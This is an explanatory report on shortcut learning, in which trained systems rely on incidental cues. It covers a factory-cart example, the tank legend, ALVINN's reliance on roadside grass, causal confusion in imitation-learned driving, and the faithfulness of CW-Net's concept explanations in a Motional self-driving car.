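# Learned systems that depend on an incidental cue, and what happens when other people change it

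## How a learned system comes to depend on the wrong signal

Machine learning makes software from examples instead of written rules. Engineers collect many past cases, each with its correct answer, called the label. The cases might be photographs labeled with the object they show, or patient records labeled with whether the patient later fell ill. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside a model, often millions of them, until the model's outputs closely match the labels. The program only reduces the error between outputs and labels, and any feature of the input that predicts the label will help it do that, whether or not the feature is the reason the label is correct.

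A model can therefore score well by using a feature that merely accompanied what its designers cared about. This report calls what they cared about the intended signal and the accompanying feature a proxy cue. While the two occur together, the examples give no reason to choose one over the other. This can lead to what researchers call shortcut learning, in which the model learns a rule that works on the training data because of a proxy cue but fails where the cue no longer accompanies the intended signal.

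*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many scattered failures under the name "shortcut learning" and shows the effect in a toy experiment. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it fell to random guessing when the shapes were put in other places, because it had learned a rule about position. Three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the pictures favored shape over the other two, although people find it the obvious choice.

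Developers normally guard against bad rules by holding back a random part of the data and testing the finished model on it. This catches a model that has only memorised its examples, but it misses a shortcut, because the held-back pictures share the coincidence that made the shortcut work. More data of the same kind doesn't help much. Cows graze on grass, so collecting more photographs of cows mostly adds more pictures of cows on grass. Geirhos and colleagues point to networks that failed to recognise a cow on a beach. To separate the cue from the object, someone has to deliberately vary them independently.

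### A controller that brakes for lamps

In an invented example, a small driverless cart carries parts around a factory yard and must brake for obstacles. Its makers train the braking controller on recorded scenes, 20% of which contain a hazard. The yard staff usually stand an amber lamp beside anything that blocks the way, so the lamp is present in 95% of the scenes with a hazard and absent from 95% of those without one. The intended signal is the obstacle itself, but the cart's mediocre sensor reads it correctly in only 85% of scenes of either kind.

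Suppose there are 1,000 scenes, 200 with a hazard and 800 clear. A controller that brakes for lamps gets 190 of the hazard scenes and 760 of the clear scenes right, 950 in all. A controller that brakes for obstacles gets 170 and 680 right, 850 in all. Braking for lamps is ten percentage points more accurate, so training that minimises errors will favour it.

If the lamp and the obstacle sensor err independently, the most accurate way for the controller to combine them is to brake only when the lamp is there and the sensor reports an obstacle. This rule is right in 95.55% of scenes, about half a percentage point more than using the lamp alone, but it still never brakes without a lamp.

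Accuracy, the share of all scenes that the controller gets right, is a crude measure, and people who evaluate detectors mostly use three others. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags. The lamp controller flags 190 of 200 hazards, so its sensitivity is 95%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that a system leaves unflagged, which for the lamp controller is 760 of 800, also 95%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to systems that give each case a score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a controller that only outputs yes or no, AUROC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.95 for the lamp and 0.85 for the obstacle.

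### Easy cues and reliable cues

The system in the yard depends on the lamp because the lamp is the more accurate signal. A system can also come to depend on a less accurate cue if that cue is easier to pick up. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated these two properties in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. They generated artificial data with two hidden features. The core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and the shortcut feature less often, but the researchers could increase the shortcut's magnitude in the input. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong, networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would.

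The same thing happened with pictures that each contained a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two features. A standard image network favoured the circle when it was four times the size of the square, even if the circle's colour was the less reliable guide. Linear models showed little of this bias. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more.

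Learned systems seem to depend on shortcuts partly because they learn them early. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports that the part of a network's output due to the shortcut settles much faster than the part due to the core feature, and proves a version of this for a simplified model of training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) links this early advantage to how much of the variation in the data the shortcut accounts for. In its test data, handwritten digits in two colours, the colour matched the label 90% of the time and accounted for about a quarter of all the variation between images. In the experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut also became easier to learn as its correlation with the right answer grew. Most of this evidence comes from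 small or artificial datasets, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size in any working product.

Whether more data solves the problem depends on what the data contains. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression and argues that more examples move a learner from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only when the improvement in prediction outweighs the added complexity. In some conditions more data makes the problem worse, because the learner starts to use complex cues that are also unreliable. In the factory yard example, more recordings could at best gain the extra half point from the combined rule, which also depends on lamps.

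### When other people move the cue

This need not cause problems for the cart's owners as long as the staff keep up their habit with the lamps. But the staff did not build the controller and may not know that it follows the lamps. An outside change occurs when people other than a system's developers remove, add or alter a proxy cue, whether or not they know about the system. The table shows how the lamp-following controller performs under several such changes.

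| The lamps | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.95 |
| Gone everywhere | 80% | 0% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Present everywhere | 20% | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |
| As many as before, but unrelated to hazards | 66% | 23% | 77% | 0.5 |

A controller that follows the obstacle stays at 85% on the first three measures, and at 0.85 on AUROC, in every row.

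Suppose the safety officer withdraws the lamps because their batteries leak. Without this cue, the cart never brakes. It misses all 200 hazards but still scores 80% for accuracy, because 80% of scenes are clear. That is only slightly below the accuracy of the obstacle controller, which misses 30 hazards. AUROC can mislead here too. Suppose the combined controller estimates the probability of a hazard and brakes when the estimate is above 50%. Without lamps, its estimate is about 7% when the sensor reports an obstacle and 0.2% when it does not, so it never brakes. These estimates still rank hazards above clear scenes well enough for an AUROC of 0.85.

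Or suppose electricians hang the same lamps along every path for the winter. The cue now appears where it does not belong, so the cart brakes all the time. Its accuracy is 20%, by far the worst in the table, but this is also the failure somebody would notice within a minute.

In the last row, the cue remains but its meaning changes. The staff start using the lamps to mark charging points. Lamps still appear in 23% of scenes, so an engineer who counted them would not notice the change.

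All of these are cases of distribution shift, which means any difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. Most distribution shifts are milder. If the yard gets busier and hazards rise from 20% of scenes to 40%, the lamp controller is still right 95% of the time, because lamps still go with hazards. Fog dims the lamp and the obstacle together, whereas removal takes away the lamp and leaves the obstacle in plain view. A busier yard has more lamps and more obstacles, but the winter lighting adds lamps alone. A change of meaning is the hardest to see in the inputs, because any single scene might have come from the training set and only the proportion in which lamps and hazards coincide has changed. Developers who take the cart to a second factory cause a distribution shift themselves and can test for it first, but they don't choose when an outside change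 happens.

A deliberate attack can take any of these forms but differs in its purpose. A saboteur might hide a lamp so that the cart crashes, carry one about to make it stop, or teach the staff a false convention. The attacker chooses the change to cause an error, and so has to know or guess what the controller responds to. The best-known attacks on image networks are adversarial examples, in which changes to a picture that are too small for a person to see make the network give a different answer. Geirhos and colleagues regard these as at least partly a result of shortcut learning. The safety officer, the electricians and the staff, by contrast, have sensible reasons of their own for the changes they make. A defence that looks for strange or hostile inputs would not flag a yard without lamps.

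### The tank legend

For decades teachers have illustrated this with a story about the United States Army. In a common version, researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then correctly sorts another 100 photographs held back for testing. But when the Pentagon tries it on its own photographs, it does no better than chance. The network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days.

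The tank story is probably untrue. Gwern Branwen collected dozens of tellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that "almost every aspect of the tank story which could vary does vary." It is set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, and the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. In some versions, the sunny pictures are the ones with the tanks. In a version that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told in 2011, the pictures differed in how two rolls of film were developed, not in the weather. The tellings that cite a source trace back to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called the story a legend. Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he retold it in a book the same year.

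Branwen's best guess is that the tank story began with a question from an audience member. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, some fifty years earlier, about a network that detected tanks. Fredkin had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anybody tested the suggestion. In 1964 Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall published work on finding tanks in aerial photographs, and Branwen thinks this may be what Fredkin heard about. Kanal later remembered the project as so successful that the Army classified the final reports. An earlier report from the same project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the image. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, adds that many people would have worked on such a project, and none of them has come forward. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue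 of AI failures, nonetheless lists the story as "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", with a copy of Branwen's debunking attached.

Branwen also concludes, more disputably, that faults of this kind are real but seldom serious, because a system that has them fails as soon as anyone tries to use it. If they were common, Branwen wrote in about 2017, people ought to have plenty of examples from systems in use or on trial in the real world, and would not need a fictional one. Some of the true cases in the same essay fit this view. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich described a project to recognise 54 classes of insect, in which student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and bubbles formed differently on different days. The classifier was surprisingly good, but a map of the image regions that influenced it showed that it was relying on the bubbles. The team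 found the problem itself, in the laboratory, and suffered only embarrassment.

But the argument assumes that the cue is already missing when the system goes into use. In the factory yard, the lamps are still there on the first day, and perhaps for years afterwards, and the cart works. We have to check the record to learn whether real systems have failed after such a delay. The tank story shows that a plausible explanation is weak evidence by itself, since Fredkin had a good hypothesis about brightness and later tellers supplied the rest. A usable case needs documents that establish what the system did before and after the change, who changed what and when, and how anyone determined that the cue was the cause.

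## An early self-driving van that steered by roadside grass

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, began building ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a neural network that steered a vehicle by camera. The fullest account is his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992).

ALVINN was a tiny network by today's standards. A computer shrank each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, and all 960 pixels fed into four hidden units. Pomerleau's earlier paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes five. The hidden units fed 30 output units, which stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. To train the network, a person drove for about four minutes while the program paired camera images with the driver's steering and adjusted the connections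 to reproduce it.

The network learned from its training images which features to steer by. Pomerleau's first paper on the system, *ALVINN*, presents this as an advantage: "the data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features". The same design could learn to follow a dirt track, a highway lane or a set of railway tracks. But it could also learn to rely on anything else that predicted the steering. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction. When it drove the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and found only weak detectors for the road and a heavy dependence on the position of the ditch.

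### The bridge

The better-known failure happened on a four-lane divided highway. Pomerleau trained a network on two miles of it, all with grass on the median. In the reduced camera image, the grass made a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The further left the vehicle was, the bigger the triangle and the more the vehicle needed to steer right. The network was meant to steer by the position of the lane, but the size of the grass patch was a good proxy for it.

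The network drove for about four miles. Then it reached a bridge where concrete barriers replaced the grass, and it swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take over.

Pomerleau had better evidence for the cause than anyone had for the tank story. In a set of 180 test images, 32 showed a guardrail on the left side of the road, and the network's average steering error on those was more than double its average on the whole set. A diagram of the connections showed large weights on the upper corners of the image, while the network made little use of the centre and bottom. When Pomerleau trained another network to discourage it from using the corners, it crossed the same bridge without trouble. The guardrail images do not isolate the effect of the missing grass, because a guardrail adds a bright object as well as hiding the grass. But the retrained network's success makes it hard to attribute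 the original failure to anything else about the bridge.

Davide Castelvecchi's 2016 Scientific American article, *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, gives some different details, placing the incident in 1991, with Pomerleau in a Humvee on "city streets". Pomerleau's early papers describe a modified Chevy van, the Navlab, which could not go faster than 20 miles per hour. But his thesis also mentions a "ruggedized" second vehicle, Navlab II, which did the highway driving at up to 55 miles per hour. Time's *On the Road with ALVINN* describes the system driving a four-wheel-drive Humvee at the same speed. So the vehicle at the bridge was most likely the Humvee, and the van was used in the earlier tests. The thesis is the better source for the kind of road, since Pomerleau wrote it soon after the event.

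According to Scientific American, Pomerleau found the cause only after extensively testing the network's responses to different images. The thesis describes a method of this kind, sensitivity analysis, which varies the position and angle of the road in the image and records how each hidden unit responds, but its worked examples come from single-lane roads. For the highway, the thesis relies on the guardrail images and the diagram of the connections. In both accounts, the network was using grass to determine the direction of the road.

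The bridge's builders removed the cue unintentionally by leaving no grass, presumably long before the network existed. This is a borderline case of an outside change, since other people built the bridge but the developer chose to drive the van there. Checking the route beforehand could have revealed the problem, if anyone had known that the network depended on grass.

### What extra training images could fix

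Pomerleau already knew that a few minutes of good driving make a narrow training set, because a competent driver stays in the middle of the lane and gives no examples of how to get back to it. The program created those examples by shifting and rotating each camera image to make 14 more, as if the vehicle were up to 0.6 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. For each new image, it calculated the steering that would bring the vehicle back to the driver's path. Having the driver swerve on purpose would have been dangerous in traffic, and the network would have learned the swerves too. The program also kept a buffer of 200 varied images, so that a long bend at the end of training would not bias the network towards turning.

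The shifted images and the buffer worked very well for the problem they addressed. On a 100-metre stretch of bicycle path, a network trained only on the raw images soon drove off the side, while one trained with both stayed on, averaging 2.7 centimetres right of centre.

The shifting also introduced a proxy cue. Moving an image sideways leaves an empty strip, and the first version of the program filled it in a way that smeared the painted road line towards the edge. The length of the smear corresponded closely to the correct steering, so the network learned to use it. Real camera images have no such smears, so the network drove poorly. Filling the strip more realistically cut the steering error on test images by 37%.

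The network that failed at the bridge had trained on shifted images, but these could not remove its dependence on grass. Shifting an image moves the grass along with the lane, so the grass still matches the correct steering in every example.

Pomerleau next tried a standard remedy, adding random speckle to the training images, but this made the steering worse. The speckle hid the thin lane markings and left the large patch of grass visible, so the less reliable feature became the more available one, in Hermann and colleagues' sense.

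Disturbing whole objects did work. In three of every four image presentations, the program changed one region, usually near the upper corners. It might turn the dark grass bright, or add a shape like a guardrail or a passing car. The network came to rely mainly on the line marking the left edge of the lane, and its error on the guardrail images fell to about its average for the whole test set. Its best run, a record for autonomous driving at the time, covered 21.2 miles and ended when the road changed width.

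Pomerleau thought a longer training drive would not have solved the problem, for a reason that also applies to the lamps in the factory yard. Because bridges are rare, a network that uses the grass steers a little better on nearly every image and badly on only a few. Its total error can therefore be lower than that of a network that ignores grass, even if the training drive includes a bridge. Disturbing the images solved this only because Pomerleau could guess that the misleading objects would appear at the edges of the view. He acknowledged that in traffic a car straight ahead can hide the central features as well.

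### The brake light

ALVINN is an early example of imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by reproducing an expert's recorded actions. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats each recorded situation as an input and the expert's action as its label. The grass ALVINN steered by was part of its surroundings, but an imitator can also come to depend on traces of earlier actions, a cue that its own behaviour changes.

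In the first version of ALVINN, one output unit indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and the program fed that answer back as an input for the next image. Since the answer almost never changes from one image to the next, the network could have scored well by copying it instead of using the image. Pomerleau prevented this by giving the input random values early in training.

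*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of the problem, a hypothetical one in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while model B's images hide it. Both models match the recordings closely, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A has learned to brake only when the light is already on.

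An invented example shows why training would favour the light. Suppose a recording has 500 frames, the driver brakes once, for 50 frames in a row, and the light follows one frame behind the pedal. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the frame where braking starts and the frame after it ends, so it is right in 99.6% of frames. A model that responds to pedestrians but misjudges one frame in 50 is right in only 98%. But in the recordings, the light came on because a human had seen a pedestrian and braked. When a model that has learned the rule drives, the light comes on only if the model brakes. The light is off at the start, so the model never brakes and the light stays off.

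The dashboard light and the next moment of braking share a common cause, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) identifies as the hazard on the road. The hazard makes the driver brake, and braking switches on the light. Held-back recordings do not expose the mistake, because a human was driving in those too. More information can therefore make a learned driver worse. The dashboard adds nothing the driver needs to decide, but it gives training an easier way to reduce the error.

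De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: two standard control problems and three Atari games. They compared models that could see the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen, with models that could not. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and all the models had almost no error on held-back demonstrations. The models that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's moves better.

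For driving, De Haan and colleagues rely on an earlier experiment by other researchers in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model given the car's recent path predicted the held-out data better than one without it. But it drove only a little over half as far, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of the same fault. The results are consistent with that explanation, but the experiment did not isolate the previous action as the cue.

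Their remedy has two stages. First they train a single network with randomly chosen inputs hidden, and give it a record of which ones are hidden, so that it contains a separate driving policy for every possible subset of inputs. With 30 inputs that is over a billion policies, so the second stage searches efficiently for the right one, using information that the recordings do not contain. The program can get this information from the expert by finding situations in which the policies' actions differ most, asking the expert what to do there, and favouring the policies that match the answer. In the car, this amounts to switching the light on by hand and seeing that the human driver ignores it. The program can also get the information from the environment by trying out different policies, recording the total reward of each run and working out which inputs help.

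On the two control problems, trying out policies recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs and identified which inputs mattered. Asking the expert also helped on those problems, and it took far fewer questions than DAgger, the usual method, in which an expert labels the situations the learner gets into. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games. The search also needs inputs that each describe one thing, and results got worse when the researchers mixed the inputs together. They tested the remedy only in simplified settings, and trying out policies on a real road would mean letting a car act on bad ones.

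*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a narrower problem, in which the designers already know that the previous action is the misleading cue. The learner then needs no expert or trial run, but someone must identify the cue first.

### Driving models in 2025 and 2026

Many current driving models are also trained to imitate human drivers. In end-to-end driving, one trained system turns camera images into a planned path. Developers often score these systems "open loop," which means the model proposes a path for a recorded scene and is scored on how far that path is from the one the human took. The proposed path is never driven, so it has no effect on the scenes that follow.

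Such scores can hide an extreme dependence on the wrong signal, so a good one is poor evidence that a model responds to the road. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes how AD-MLP, a simple model with no view of the road, got competitive scores on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. The model received only the car's own motion, its past path and a navigation command. Most of the recorded driving is fairly straight, so continuing the current motion is usually close to what the human driver did. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reports that even for models with cameras, removing what they perceive changes the usual nuScenes scores very little.

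The easy scenes are part of the problem. *DriveE2E* (2025) used more varied scenes, and AD-MLP had the largest open-loop error and also drove worst in closed-loop simulation, where the model's actions determine what it encounters next. Open-loop tests may therefore still be useful if the scenes are hard enough, though *DriveE2E* also treats closed-loop tests as essential. *LaWanle* (2026) cites tests on safety-critical events in which strong open-loop results did not carry over.

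Closed-loop tests have faults too. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examined Bench2Drive, the dominant benchmark of this type, and found that its score for passenger comfort mostly measured how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. The benchmark can also give a model a navigation target quite different from those in its training data, which changes a signal the model may depend on.

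*CausalVAD* (2026) proposes retraining a model to break misleading associations. In its example, a model that links intersections with slowing down might brake at an empty intersection or react late to a braking car away from intersections. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and looks for objects that strongly influence the planned path but should not matter on physical grounds.

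None of this solves the problem in general. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews the known variants, including cars that stay stopped because a stopped car in the recordings usually stayed stopped. It concludes that each variant has needed its own fix and that nobody has shown a fix for one to work on another. The general alternative is to keep asking an expert while the system runs, which takes a lot of the expert's time. More data does not always help either. In the robot-control setup the paper analyses, copying an input reproduces part of the training target exactly, so the shortcut is the correct solution to the training problem however many demonstrations there are.

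## A self-driving car that kept stopping after the traffic cone was removed

ALVINN was small enough for Pomerleau to draw its connections on a page. The planner in a current self-driving car, which chooses the path and speed after other parts have detected nearby objects, is much harder to inspect. When the car stops for no visible reason, the person behind the wheel has to guess why.

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that shows some of its reasons on a display. The researchers work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Motional, a self-driving car company. Nature published the study in September 2026, two years after the preprint. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), who works at Motional, writes that the tests took place on a private track and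 on public roads around Las Vegas, with a safety driver in the car. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* mentions only the private track. Tomov's account is probably right, because Tomov is one of the study's two senior authors.

### How the planner chooses a path

The planner is a modified version of DriveIRL, which Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues built at Motional and described in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). DriveIRL receives a map and a list of the surrounding road users, each with a type, a position and a speed, rather than raw camera images. Hand-written code then generates paths, usually 50 to 150 of them, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration, and discards any that fail a safety check. A small neural network scores the rest, and the car follows the path with the highest score. There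 is no separate command to stop, so the car stops when a stopping path scores highest.

The network learns to score paths from recordings of skilled human drivers. Training converts each path's score into a probability by dividing the exponential of the score by the sum of the exponentials for all the paths. It then adjusts the network to make the human's path more probable. Because this is another form of imitation, the planner can learn to rely on anything that tended to accompany a human driver's stops.

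The experimental planner in the new study learned from only 80 hours of driving, while DriveIRL learned from more than 500. Tomov calls the experimental planner an earlier version with "notable gaps". Its faults are not evidence about the fully driverless cars in which Motional began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas in December 2026 (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*).

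### A layer of named concepts

Kenny and colleagues call their addition CW-Net, short for Concept-Wrapper Network. It keeps most of the planner and replaces the final scoring layer. The new layer converts the planner's internal numbers into a value for each of a set of named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The score of a path then depends on those values and nothing else. In symbols, the chosen path is

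$$\tau^{*} = \arg\max_{\tau \in T} \; h\big(c(z(x,\tau))\big)$$

Here x is the scene, T is the set of candidate paths, and τ is one of them. The planner's remaining layers turn the scene and the path into a list of internal numbers, z. The concept layer, c, turns z into concept values, and h turns those values into a score. The "arg max" picks the path with the highest score.

In an invented example, a car scores two candidate paths, driving on and stopping, using only two concepts, "making progress" and "approaching stopped vehicle". Each path's score is its progress value minus three times its stopped-vehicle value, and the car takes the path with the higher score. Stopping has a value of 0 on both concepts, so it scores 0. Driving on has a progress value of 1. If its stopped-vehicle value is 0.2, it scores 0.4 and the car drives on. If that value rises to 0.7, driving on scores −1.1 and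 the car stops, whether or not there is a vehicle on the road.

This design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which tested it on grading osteoarthritis and identifying bird species. The concept layer is called the bottleneck because everything the final step uses has to pass through it. According to MIT News, the researchers trained CW-Net's version on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained it to reproduce the original planner's driving decisions.

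### The pick-up zone

Kenny and colleagues report three situations in which the display changed what the driver believed about the car. They dropped a fourth, so the incidents are selected and are weak evidence of how often such a display helps.

In one case, the car stopped in a pick-up zone and the driver blamed the zone. But the car moved again once it was away from parked vehicles, which suggests that they had caused the stop. Pick-up zones are usually full of parked vehicles, so a driver couldn't identify the cause from stops in several zones, and a planner couldn't learn the difference from recordings of such places. A driver who blamed the zone would not expect the car to stop on an ordinary street with a row of parked cars.

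This is fairly weak evidence by itself, because moving a car changes much more than its distance to parked vehicles. The researchers also used a different version of CW-Net here, which ran in parallel with the planner and whose concepts did not choose the path. The display might still have been right about the cause, but the formula above does not guarantee this.

### The cone

On another occasion the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers took the cone away, but the car still stopped in the same place. Meanwhile, the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose, although there was no vehicle there.

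Removing the cone was a simple counterfactual test because it changed one feature of the scene and kept the rest the same. The car still stopped, so it didn't need the cone in order to stop at that spot. The driver's theory was the obvious explanation and about as plausible as Fredkin's untested suggestion about the tank detector, but one short experiment showed that it was wrong.

If the cone had not been removed, the team might have spent time on the wrong repair. Engineers who believed the cone was causing the stops could have collected more recordings of cones or taught the planner to ignore them, and the car would have kept stopping. A safety driver with the same belief would have relaxed wherever there were no cones.

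The concept display narrowed the search by replacing a theory about cones with one about stopped vehicles. Tomov writes that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle based on its training data, and that the explanation helped the researchers understand and eventually resolve the problem. The planner was meant to respond to something blocking the way, but it was evidently responding to something else. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that a concept does not show why it was triggered, so the display did not identify the proxy cue. It might have been the shape of the road, a distant object or an error in an earlier part of the car's software.

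### The cyclist

In the third incident, a separate rule-based system applied the brakes as the car approached a cyclist. The car stopped consistently, so the safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but CW-Net's concepts indicated that it was not. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision.

The two accounts differ slightly on the fault. MIT News says the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist", while Tomov says the car as a whole did detect the cyclist but the planner did not base its decisions on that. Both can be true if other parts of the car detected the cyclist and the planner did not use the information. In that case this was not shortcut learning, because the planner left the cyclist out of its decisions rather than replacing the cyclist with a proxy cue.

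The display would have been weak evidence on its own, because a low value for "close to cyclist" could also mean that the concept layer had missed a cyclist the planner was responding to. The case is convincing because the follow-up analysis traced the braking to the backup. The safety driver had already become more cautious around the cyclist after seeing the display, and the analysis showed that this caution was justified.

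Motional's earlier work shows how thoroughly a backup can hide a planner's faults. Kenny and colleagues ran CW-Net on the car through Lab2Car, a program that Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) built so that engineers could test experimental planners safely. It takes a rough path from the planner, works out where the car may be at each moment, and calculates a safe and comfortable path within those limits. Heim and colleagues tested it on a private track with a different learned planner, Urban Driver. When Lab2Car ignored moving road users, the safety driver had to take over twice because the planner failed to stop for a vehicle ahead. With limits for moving road users switched on, nobody had to take over to prevent a collision, although the car drove about 12 times as far. In simulations of 1,602 scenes, the average number of front collisions per scene fell from 0.063 to 0.008 with the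 best setting.

Urban Driver was the same in both conditions, so anyone who judged it by the car's behaviour would have been judging Lab2Car. This is a risk if different people maintain the two parts. A team trying to reduce needless braking might sensibly relax the backup's rules without knowing that the planner depended on them for cyclists. The car would then stop less reliably for cyclists, even though neither the planner nor the road had changed.

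### What the drivers and the online participants gained

Three incidents with professional safety drivers can show little more than that a display is sometimes useful. Kenny and colleagues therefore ran an online study with 120 people, using situations recorded on the roads of Las Vegas. MIT News describes these participants as non-experts and reports that the explanations significantly improved their predictions of what the car would do.

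That is a good reason to show people the concepts, but it is weaker evidence that the concepts are accurate. The concept values come from the same internal numbers that control the car, so they can help people predict a stop even if the concepts are misnamed. Someone who learns that the car tends to stop when the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" rises can treat a rise as a warning without believing there is a stopped vehicle ahead.

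CW-Net drove almost as well as leading driving algorithms, with a difference of less than 1%, according to Tomov. Its concepts were much less reliable, with a mean accuracy of 54% in the preprint. Recall was 77%, meaning that the layer caught about three-quarters of the true cases, but precision was 23%, meaning that more than three out of four flags were false.

If a single concept had exactly these values, it would be present in about 164 of 1,000 scenes. The layer would flag it in 126 of those scenes and also in about 422 others, roughly half of the scenes where it was absent. A layer that never flagged the concept would be right in 84% of scenes. The published figures are averages over many concepts, so the layer must do better on some and worse on others. The averages still cast some doubt on MIT News's statement that CW-Net produces accurate explanations.

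### Whether the explanations are faithful

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful", meaning that the concepts on the display determine the car's behaviour. When the concept layer is in control, the scene can affect the score in the formula only through the concepts, so the values on the display cause the choice of path. CW-Net is better in this respect than the many systems that explain a decision afterwards, in fluent language that may have nothing to do with how it was made.

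But this guarantee covers the numbers, not the names the driver reads. The number is called "approaching stopped vehicle" only because training pushed it to match human labels, and the match was poor, with an average precision of 23%. When the car stopped at the cone, the planner may have represented a stopped vehicle where there was none, as Tomov says. Or the number may also respond to other things, in which case its name misled everybody who read it. The display would look the same in both cases, but the low precision is a reason to take the second explanation seriously.

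A further reason for doubt is that the values in other concept layers often carry information that is not in the concept labels, an effect researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed this with handwritten digits. They trained a network to give the probability that a digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5, using images that included neither digit. The correct answer was always no, so the labels held no information. Yet a second network that saw only the two probabilities could tell odd digits from even ones 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability of being one, and these small differences provide some information about which digit it is.

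The same could happen in the invented example of the two paths. Suppose the display lights up only when the stopped-vehicle value passes 0.5. The score for driving on is 0.4 when that value is 0.2, but −0.2 when it is 0.4. The car would stop in the second case with nothing on the display, and training could make values below 0.5 carry any information that helped in imitating the planner.

Training can make this worse if it rewards the final answer as well as the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues created synthetic data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the correct answer was yes if at least two were true. They gave a model labels for only two of the concepts and trained it on the concepts and the answer together. A network that used the true values of those two concepts reached an AUROC of 0.875. The model reached 0.999, so it must have encoded information about the third concept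 in the outputs meant for the other two. CW-Net's training also rewarded matching both the concept labels and the planner's decisions.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes this to standard training, which requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept but does not prevent it from containing more. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire input and still meet the requirement. The paper proposes adding a penalty for the extra information.

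The closest comparison is with other concept layers added, like CW-Net's, to an already trained network. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts in such layers with random, meaningless combinations of the network's internal numbers. With enough of these combinations, the models classified images nearly as well as the original network, and about as well as models with the same number of real concepts. In another experiment, using artificial images of coloured and textured shapes, they replaced the trained final step with the correct rule for getting from concepts to answers. If the concept values had matched their names, this rule should have worked well. Instead, one model's accuracy fell from 100% to 4%, close to the 3% or so expected from guessing, which showed that its trained final step had relied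 on something other than the named concepts.

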